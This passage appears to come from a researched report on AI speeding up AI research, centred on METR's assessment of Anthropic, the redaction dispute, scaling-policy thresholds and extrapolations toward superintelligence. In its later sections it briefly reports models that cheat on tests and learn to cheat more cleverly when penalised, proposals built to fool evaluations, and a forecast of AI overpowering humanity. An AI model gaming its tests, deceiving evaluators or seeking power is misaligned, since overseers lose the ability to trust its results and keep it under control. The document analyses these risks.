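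The return to research also depends on how laboratories divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. Outsiders have rough estimates for staff and experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues found no spending data for agents, whose use OpenAI says has grown quickly.

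## November 2026: an outside assessment of Anthropic

AI companies hold most of the data needed for these calculations. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It published its findings on 5 November, concluding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This is the best public evidence that AI measurably speeds up AI research, but it is hard to check because much of it is secret.

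### What METR could see

METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what they received. It includes:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- past improvements in algorithms, data and the use of chips
- the computing power that went into each kind of training
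- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- spending on AI agents, and records of code written
- staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but particularly sensitive topics were off limits. In a few cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration collected data for METR, ran analyses and commented on its work. Their expertise must have helped, but some of the evidence METR saw had been analysed by Anthropic itself.

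METR isn't paid for such work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that donations fund METR, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR depends on this access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though Anthropic's own incentives were mixed.

The result surprised some of the people who produced it. METR had thought a large acceleration was unlikely, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Its staff still disagreed after seeing the evidence, but most of those who worked on the project came to believe that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

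Scores for three models that Anthropic had not released were among the most useful data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. The article describes these models as the systems behind the acceleration, but they can't have caused most of it, since the faster growth began in October 2025 and Model 2 was not finished until nine months later. The models matter mainly as extra data points showing Anthropic's capabilities after its last public release.

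### Two years of progress in one

METR's main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

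METR's overall judgement, which also takes account of the evidence it could not publish, is a factor of about two. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Other ways of making the estimate give quite different answers:

| Estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, including unreleased models | 1.9× (1.5× to 2.8×) |
| AECI, without the newest unreleased models | about 1.7× |
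| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from other laboratories included | 1.4× |
| After allowing for a one-off jump from a larger training run | about 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (1.3× to 3×) |

The 1.7 figure comes from the system card, a safety document that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed its own higher figure to having data on newer models.

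### Reasons to doubt the factor of two

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9. The lower end would mean that hardly anything had changed. But Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that METR tried other statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, and also left out particular models, and that almost every version gave a result near two. The extremes therefore seem to come from a few of the analyses.

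The drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included is a bigger problem. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models were. If Anthropic was catching up, some of its progress came from ideas others had already shown to work, and a company can copy an idea much faster than it can discover one. Its pace would then overstate how fast the field was moving, and some of the acceleration would have ended once it caught up. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make even an ordinary year look fast. But Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of the feedback loop centred on efficiency gains, checked METR's result against public data. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but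 ended up convinced by it.

Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually produce a one-time jump in ability. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the past year, but 5 of those points came from the jump. Without the jump, the index would have risen by 14 points, or 1.4 times the old pace, which is roughly the ratio Ord finds.

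METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not fully answer Ord. Computing power can grow at the same average rate as before and still reach the models in large steps, so a year that contains a large step will look faster than a year that falls between two. Readers can't tell whether METR saw enough of Anthropic's compute data to rule this out.

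The scores of models trained after Mythos are a partial test of whether the jump explains all of the apparent acceleration. If it does, they should rise at the old pace from a higher starting point. thezvi argues that the released models alone could fit this explanation, but that the unreleased ones make it untenable. However, three models finished within about four months provide few points for estimating a new slope. Even Ord's correction leaves an acceleration of 1.4, so both sides accept that Anthropic's pace has increased and disagree about how much.

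It is also unclear which abilities have accelerated. AECI consists largely of tasks whose answers a program or marking scheme can check, so it would barely reflect any improvement in the research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking in their agents. METR lists the focus on verifiable tasks as one reason its estimate may be too high.

But the index can also miss real progress. According to Rodriguez, METR noted that scores on mathematics tests were not rising much faster than before, even though AI systems had begun to solve famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A test stops measuring improvement once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, and a point gained near the top may represent more ability than a point gained lower down.

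### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure it reached partly by eliminating other causes. It ruled out the obvious candidate, faster growth in training compute. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders can't see how METR weighed the remaining possibilities.

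Progress sped up around October 2025, at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This timing fits AI as a cause, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's share grew later. If so, the date of the speedup is weak evidence for AI's role. Better evidence would be that the faster pace continued after those other causes faded.

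Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them a great deal. One researcher told METR that the company had found very promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Agents succeeded in a similar way in Anthropic's published experiments. In informal polls on Slack in October, staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

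Infobae reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and individuals can become much faster without the company advancing at the same rate. METR's earlier trial with programmers gave it another reason for caution.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a figure as high as 12 is nevertheless about what a doubled pace requires. She now works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Her reasoning has three steps:

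1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She puts the necessary factor at about 2.5 to 3.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, she uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 and gets a labour gain of 4 to 9.
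3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help than reaching it did. This brings her estimate of the current gain to perhaps 10.

The first two steps can be written as a formula. Let *k* be the overall acceleration, and let training compute and algorithmic efficiency have grown at the rates *g*<sub>c</sub> and *g*<sub>a</sub> before it began. If AI causes the whole acceleration, it must multiply researchers' labour by

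$$\left(1+(k-1)\,\frac{g_c+g_a}{g_a}\right)^2.$$

When the two growth rates are equal, the result depends strongly on *k*:

| Overall acceleration | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Necessary gain in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |

METR's range for the overall acceleration therefore corresponds to a labour gain of 2.6 to 25. The staff's answer of 12 falls inside this range, but so would 4 or 20, so the agreement that Cotra finds does little to confirm either estimate. The calculation also assumes that the labour gain is the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, a threefold speed-up would need a labour gain of only about 5. The calculation does show that staff at a research organisation can be right that they are ten times as productive even when the organisation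 is moving only twice as fast.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people, and that contributions from AI working entirely alone matter much less. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. This fits Anthropic's own automation index, which rated none of the work as fully autonomous. METR did see some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and researchers reported early examples from several parts of the training process.

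METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, chips for experiments, and data that might stop progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a serious one. This bears on the dispute over whether faster researchers would end up waiting for chips. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it has little confidence in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted this analysis too, so it cannot settle the questions that Whitfill and Wu left open.

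### The dispute over the redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

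McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He called this a trade-off and said he thought Anthropic had made the right choice, though it was still weighing the pros and cons.

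The road map argument is serious. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research because the company has found a good way to organise agents, a detailed account of the method could help every competitor. The argument is weaker for the size of the effect, because knowing that a certain kind of training had become three times as efficient might tell competitors where to look but little about how to achieve the same result. Yet KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates of acceleration. A company about to sell shares has its own reasons to keep such numbers private. McCandlish gave commercial sensitivity as one of his two grounds for the redactions, but readers can't tell which ground explains which redaction.

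The secrecy also makes it difficult to argue with METR's conclusion. When Ord questioned the benchmark trend, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the trend was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Rodriguez adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. This may well be true, and Ord's objection does not address evidence he has not seen. But critics can challenge only the published evidence, and outsiders cannot judge whether the redacted evidence is stronger. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

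According to thezvi, the redactions were worth accepting if there could have been no report without them, but he would have liked fewer. He also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows, which would let someone other than METR examine the evidence without revealing it to competitors. McCandlish thinks the assessment shows the value of the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has agreed to host permanently. More evaluators could test one another's judgement, but the public would gain little if Anthropic could still redact their reasons.

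### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

METR's finding had consequences inside Anthropic because of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards it will adopt as its models become more dangerous. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 treats the threshold as met when two conditions hold:

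1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

How much growth the factor of two implies depends on the baseline, which HeadTopics' *Anthropic impulsa IA autoevolutiva ante alertas de riesgos catastróficos* gives as progress between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic's 2025 policy used the same baseline and estimated that effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, had grown about 35-fold a year over that period. Two years of such progress in one would have meant roughly thousandfold growth (35²).

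Anthropic's own statements moved closer to the threshold over several months. In May, METR found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One criticism was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of it. The November findings describe something very similar, with research moving much faster while people still direct it.

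The August risk report described the situation on 15 July. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements well. One test that still showed a clear difference measured how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, gives scores of 62.8% for Model 2, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

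In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 later put it at 1.7. METR's review of the August report, published alongside the assessment, found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. Part of the problem, Rodriguez explains, is that Anthropic's public text said progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The public statement was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed that the figure was so close to the threshold that ordinary statistical error could put the true value above it.

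Being twice as fast as in the past is also different from being twice as fast as without AI. Suppose Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times, as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could therefore correctly say that AI had not doubled its speed and still meet the threshold, because the policy compares the current pace with the past and requires only that AI plausibly explain the increase.

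Cotra read METR's report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion is reasonable but depends on two approximations. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not contain Anthropic's fastest sustained progress before AI began to help. If progress was 25% faster in some earlier period, METR's doubling would be only 1.6 times the policy's baseline.

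Anthropic gave its own assessment in its share offering documents, which were first filed publicly on 26 October and amended on 2 November, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The amended version said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company had not determined that any current model exceeded it and was still assessing the data. Anthropic also told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible, and that it was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control.

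Anthropic amended the filing again on 10 November, five days after METR's report. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) focuses on this version's share price, which would value the company at up to $1.02 trillion. The filing also treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays a report by Gizmodo. Anthropic based this on the current pace and on what it expected from its next models. Since the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, the filing does not establish that Anthropic's pace had already doubled. It also does not mean that Claude could improve itself without people.

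The change from "may imminently meet" to "met" within eight days probably reflects a judgement about existing data more than any new development in the models. Such a statement is fairly credible in a share-offering document, because a company can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about a known risk. But as 杨 notes, the disclosure also advertises how capable the company's technology is.

Anthropic had planned that, by the time it reached this threshold, it would make its models much harder to steal and monitor everything happening in its own AI development. Rodriguez writes that the filing stated only that Anthropic was evaluating the implications, not what it would do. In his 5 November statement, McCandlish had promised a report within weeks with the company's analysis of its pace, its position under the policy, and new safety and security steps. HeadTopics reported that Anthropic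 had put a plan of precautions into effect days before the shares began trading.

On the eve of Anthropic's stock-market debut, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, accused the company of using safety as an image to attract investors and employees. It also argued that warning about self-improving AI contradicts rushing to build it. The accusation about motives is hard to prove or disprove. The alleged contradiction is easier to assess, because Anthropic's policy attaches safeguards to faster progress but, according to these accounts, crossing the threshold did not oblige the company to slow down.

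### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI has its own thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model counts as High if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A High rating therefore describes strong assistance and does not imply that the model can improve itself without people. OpenAI requires tighter security for models with this rating.

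The next level, Critical, covers fully automated AI research. OpenAI can recognise it in either of two ways. One is a research agent that outperforms the best human scientists. The other is making improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. That fivefold speedup is much larger than Anthropic's doubling, and well above even the factor of three at the top of METR's range for Anthropic. The High level has no comparable number, so two evaluators with the same productivity data could disagree about whether a model had reached it.

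## From faster research to superintelligence: what the extrapolation assumes

The thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI measure how fast AI is improving, which does not by itself give a date for superintelligence. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra wrote in the subtitle of a post that if acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She was not simply predicting this, and Mother Jones reports that she agreed with critics that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

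### What the tenfold gain assumes

Cotra's estimate in Section 7, that a doubled pace requires about a tenfold gain in researchers' labour, depends on an assumption at each step:

| Step | Result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2× | Benchmarks with clear answers represent capability in general |
| Algorithmic progress | 2–3× | Training compute grew at its old rate, and AI caused most of the acceleration |
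| Researchers' labour | 4–9× | Labour and experiments matter equally, and chips for experiments did not grow faster |
| Labour, once easy discoveries run out | about 10× | The faster pace has lasted only several months |

The assumption about training compute holds up well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. It cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold to sixfold a year. At those rates, if compute growth doesn't speed up, algorithms would have to improve 2.8 to 3.3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. This is close to Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3, before she widened it to allow for uncertainty.

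Giving labour and experiments equal weight has less support. Cotra did so for simplicity, and Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure how well one can replace the other was inconclusive. But if research needed labour and chips in strictly fixed proportions, extra labour could not have sped up algorithmic progress this much. METR's finding, if correct, is therefore some evidence that a shortage of chips was not yet an absolute limit.

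Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labour to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. If doubling the staff raises output by 74%, as in the example in Section 6, matching a tenfold gain in speed would take about 18 times as many people. Much of AI's help comes from agents working in parallel, so the number of agents is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes.

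### How a doubled pace leads to superintelligence in a year

Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and has made two in the past year. Rodriguez illustrates two units of progress in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that could not look at a photo. Two years later, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole messaging app.

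If every two units of progress double the pace again, the next two take six months, the two after that take three months, and the following two take six weeks. The times add up to one year, however many units remain. But the same doubling from one unit a year to two also fits much slower futures:

| After each further two units, the pace | Next three paces | Time for 10 units | Time for 20 units |
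|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2×, 2×, 2× | 5 years | 10 years |
| Rises by half as much as last time | 2.5×, 2.75×, 2.9× | 3.6 years | 6.9 years |
| Rises by the same amount as last time | 3×, 4×, 5× | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
| Doubles | 4×, 8×, 16× | 11.6 months | 12 months |

We can't tell which row is right from one observed change in pace. Even the times in the bottom row depend on when the next doubling comes. If the pace stays at 2× for the next two units and only then starts doubling, they all become about a year longer. *Quickly, There's No Time* warns that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

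The table also leaves out how many units away superintelligence is, which nobody knows. This distance matters a great deal in every row except the bottom one, where it has little effect, the same weakness that titotal found in the growth curve of *AI 2027*. The unit is also uncertain, because a steady rise in benchmark scores doesn't necessarily mean a steady rise in ability. Genewein and colleagues say that capability might grow exponentially with effective compute, only linearly while effective compute grows exponentially, or at some rate in between.

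The type of growth in the bottom row is called hyperbolic. Genewein and colleagues note that in real systems, obstacles usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where on the curve this slowdown would happen for automated AI research. If it happened only after AI had far surpassed people, it would be too late to change the date of superintelligence.

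thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and found that AI could lead research there by mid-2027 and almost fully automate it by the end of that year. Todd says this agrees with other methods. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because his figures and METR's largely describe the same company over the same few months, and anything unusual about that period would affect both.

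### Whether the faster pace can last

Faster research uses up easy discoveries sooner, so AI must help more and more just to keep the pace doubled. The September model by Cunningham and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how much more. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, and AI makes algorithms improve *m* times as fast for *t* years. If labour and experiments matter equally and the return to research is *r*, AI must by then have multiplied researchers' labour by

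$$\left(m \times 3^{(m-1)t/r}\right)^2.$$

A higher return means that further gains take less extra effort. The table uses a twofold speed-up in algorithmic progress, the low end of Cotra's range, with two of the returns from Section 6:

| Time at the faster pace | Labour gain needed, return of 1 | Labour gain needed, return of 1.89 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4× | 4× |
| 6 months | 12× | 7× |
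| 12 months | 36× | 13× |
| 18 months | 108× | 23× |

Anthropic staff reported a gain of about 12 in October, which fits either half a year at the faster pace with a return of 1, or nearly a full year with a return of 1.89. With a threefold speed-up and a return of 1, they would need a gain of 729 after a year. Cotra's estimate of 10 therefore makes sense only if the speed-up is near the bottom of her range or very recent, or if the difficulty of finding discoveries rises fairly slowly.

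For the doubled pace of progress to last, the gain would have to keep growing ninefold a year if the return to research is 1, and about threefold if it is 1.89. According to The Indian Express, staff reported twice as much benefit from the newest internal model as from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If "a few" means four, the gain was growing eightfold a year. At that rate, the doubled pace would just about last with the lower return, and progress would keep accelerating with the higher one. The reports come from informal polls, so they can't settle the question, but they suggest that a modest disagreement about the return to research separates people who expect a temporary boost from people who expect an explosion.

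METR's doubling is compatible with the September calculation, in which AI's help fell short of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. That calculation held staff and chips fixed, but Anthropic has been adding both. A company that keeps adding staff and chips can stay at twice its old pace even if its AI feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

A tenfold gain in labour does not raise the average gain per point above the threshold. If labour and experiments matter equally, it increases total research effort by a factor of 3.2. The September calculation started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and covered 16 points on the Epoch index. Anthropic's newest models score higher still, so the increase is spread over more than 16 points and averages at most 7.5% a point, about half of what the group said was necessary.

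The most recent points could still be above the threshold. If the newest internal model scores five points higher than Mythos 5, the doubling that staff reported means each point added about 7% to research effort. If it scores only two points higher, each point added about 19%. thezvi quotes METR's conclusion that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, because METR saw no serious bottleneck, though it may have missed one.

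METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the faster pace, but running agents also takes chips, as Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, has pointed out. Laboratories now use far more computing power to write code, design experiments and generate data with AI than they did before October 2025. If the faster pace depends on increasing that use every few months, money and chip supplies will limit it. More efficient models could ease that limit by letting the same chips run more agents.

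### From gradable tasks to all cognitive work

Anthropic could keep its doubled pace for years without reaching superintelligence if progress is limited to tasks that a program can grade. Superintelligence also covers work such as negotiating, managing people and judging which questions matter.

The way models are trained explains the gap between gradable tasks and the rest. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. A laboratory can generate a million mathematics problems, have a model attempt them and reward the correct answers. It can't do the same for a company's strategy, because nobody knows which answer was right until years later, if ever. Salvaggio accepts that the new abilities are real, but he objects to assuming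 that the other abilities an AI would need to improve itself are advancing at the same pace.

His main evidence is the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which covered only two research projects. Agents did the engineering for both but handled failed ideas badly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a broader assessment based on expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop. It identified eight limitations that separate large language models from systems that could automate most cognitive work, along with evidence that would indicate progress on each.

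One much-discussed limitation is sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each example. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. This was possible because the rules of chess determine exactly what happens after each move and who has won. Companies now build artificial environments for other kinds of work, but a model that practises negotiating in one learns to negotiate with whatever the designers put there. People learn from far fewer examples, so they can become good at work that offers little practice. According to the article, AI will probably need a new approach to match them.

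Those who expect a fast transition answer that AI does not have to be good at everything before progress accelerates. It could first become good at AI research and then find a better way to learn. In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and their co-authors argued that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He expects much faster progress within a year or two, which could soon lead to billions of agents that are better than the best people at almost everything.

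The comparison with mathematics supports part of this argument. An AI can test a change that makes training cheaper almost as easily as it can check a proof, and many model improvements are changes like this. It is harder to test whether a new learning method will work for skills that have no good test. In the fast scenario, automated researchers must discover such a method using abilities they developed mainly on tasks that can be graded. That may be possible, since human researchers also develop ideas in simple settings before applying them elsewhere, but no published experiment shows AI doing it.

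Even people who expect AI to master AI research soon may expect a delay before it masters other fields. Salvaggio cites Dwarkesh Patel's November prediction that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were "a couple of months away", and that AIs as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030 or earlier. On that view, the delay could be up to about three years, and matching the best experts is still a lower standard than superintelligence.

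An intelligence explosion could be close even if AI has made little progress on messy work. In *a distillation of ajeya cotra and arvind narayanan*, Cotra worries that companies will aim AI mainly at AI and hardware research and earn just enough to keep going. They might not bother to build an excellent personal assistant, because doing so would be much easier after the explosion. The public could then see mediocre assistants until progress took off. She asked Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of sudden change, whether he would think differently if companies began trusting AI to work at the level of a team leader, make purchasing decisions and move significant amounts of money. He replied that this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. If Cotra is right about the companies' priorities, that evidence may come too late to serve as a warning.

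### Telling real improvements from false ones

AI can propose far more changes to a model than people can, but somebody or something has to identify the good ones. Suppose one proposal in ten is good, and a quick test accepts 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the test accepts 90 good ones and 90 bad ones. If easy discoveries run out and only one proposal in a hundred is good, the test accepts 9 good ones and 99 bad ones. Generating more proposals does not improve this ratio.

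A second test with the same accuracy would leave about 8 good proposals and 10 bad ones, but it would require 108 more experiments. An abundance of ideas therefore makes chips for experiments more valuable. The second test also helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first's. That condition fails if models learn to deceive their tests, because a proposal designed to fool one test may well fool the next. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

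The problem grows as AI approaches superintelligence, because people then have to judge work that they could not have done. This is manageable where checking is easier than solving, as in mathematics, but much harder for a plan whose results take ten years to appear. Genewein and colleagues set a particularly demanding standard by describing superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. No benchmark with answers written by a few experts could show that a system had met that standard. Anyone who forecasts superintelligence within a year therefore has to assume that laboratories can build it and can recognise which changes bring them closer to it.

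Thorough assessment also takes time. METR's team worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks. At twice the old pace, those weeks would bring 22 weeks' worth of ordinary progress, and at eight times, about 20 months' worth. The results would describe models the laboratory had long since replaced. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and develop safeguards.

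Slow evaluation, however, limits a company's pace only if the company waits for reliable results. Otherwise it can keep training models while knowing less about them, and some of its supposed improvements will be false. AISI points out that as AI does more of the work, each generation has more influence over the next, so an undetected flaw could carry over.

### Chips, factories and laboratories

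Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines more chips, better chips and better algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, ten years of progress would be a ten-billionfold increase. If that increase happened in one year, little of it could come from more or better chips. Chip factories take years to build, so even an AI that designed a much better chip would hardly change the supply within the year.

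At the old rate, training compute would grow about fourfold in that time. Algorithms would have to provide the remaining factor of 2.5 billion, which is about 20 years of progress at the old rate of threefold a year. If superintelligence were only four years away at the old pace, algorithms would have to improve 2,500-fold, which is about seven years of progress. Nobody knows whether so much improvement is possible without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency gains from new algorithms depend on scale, which gives some reason for doubt. On the other hand, people can learn from very little data, which suggests that much better methods exist.

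The shortage of chips matters less over longer periods. A five-year forecast of superintelligence can include new factories, more power stations and several generations of chips. It can also include AI's help in designing them, which a one-year forecast mostly cannot. Physical limits are therefore a much stronger objection to "within a year" than to "within a few years", the timeline that Hinton described to Congress.

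Superintelligence does not require robots, because the definition covers only cognitive work, but some cognitive work depends on physical experiments. An AI could propose a thousand drugs in a day and still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond before learning which ones work. It might become better than any scientist at choosing experiments long before it had many results, so slow experiments would hold back its discoveries more than its abilities.

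Forecasts about what a superintelligence would do also depend on these extra steps. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as expecting AI systems that come out of the feedback loop to "very quickly develop novel weapons" and easily overpower humanity. A weapon still requires materials, equipment and somebody or something to build it. A very capable AI might speed these steps up or persuade people to help, but benchmark scores provide no evidence about how long that would take. Genewein and colleagues also caution that superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

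### Weak and strong recursion

Ball argues that the debate conflates two processes, which he calls weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps produce more or better versions of itself. For example, ironworkers used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball says that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened. He finds ample evidence of weak recursion in METR's report and the companies' figures, but almost none of strong recursion. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them.

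Other assessments support him on the facts. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, found that no system that companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. AISI likewise says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Both statements describe what was publicly known in autumn 2026. Sarma and colleagues also point out that laboratories do not systematically report how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI's ideas.

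The distinction helps show who controls AI development, but it does not determine how fast AI improves. In the September model, acceleration can sustain itself even if people still choose the goals, and may not do so even with full automation. Ball accepts that weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than it ever has. The absence of strong recursion is therefore a good reason to reject the claim that AI already builds its own successors, but it is not enough to reject short timelines.

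Two categories may also be too few to track what happens next. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a preprint by scientists in China that defines five levels of self-improvement. People lead development at the lower levels, and AI takes on more of it at the higher ones. A laboratory could move through several of these levels before Ball would call the process strong recursion.

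Salvaggio questions the word "self" in self-improvement. He asks what is improving itself when many agents share the same training and a program written by someone else grades their work. He argues that if an AI trains only on its own output and judges the results by its own standards, its errors can build up like the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. A useful loop needs variety and outside correction.

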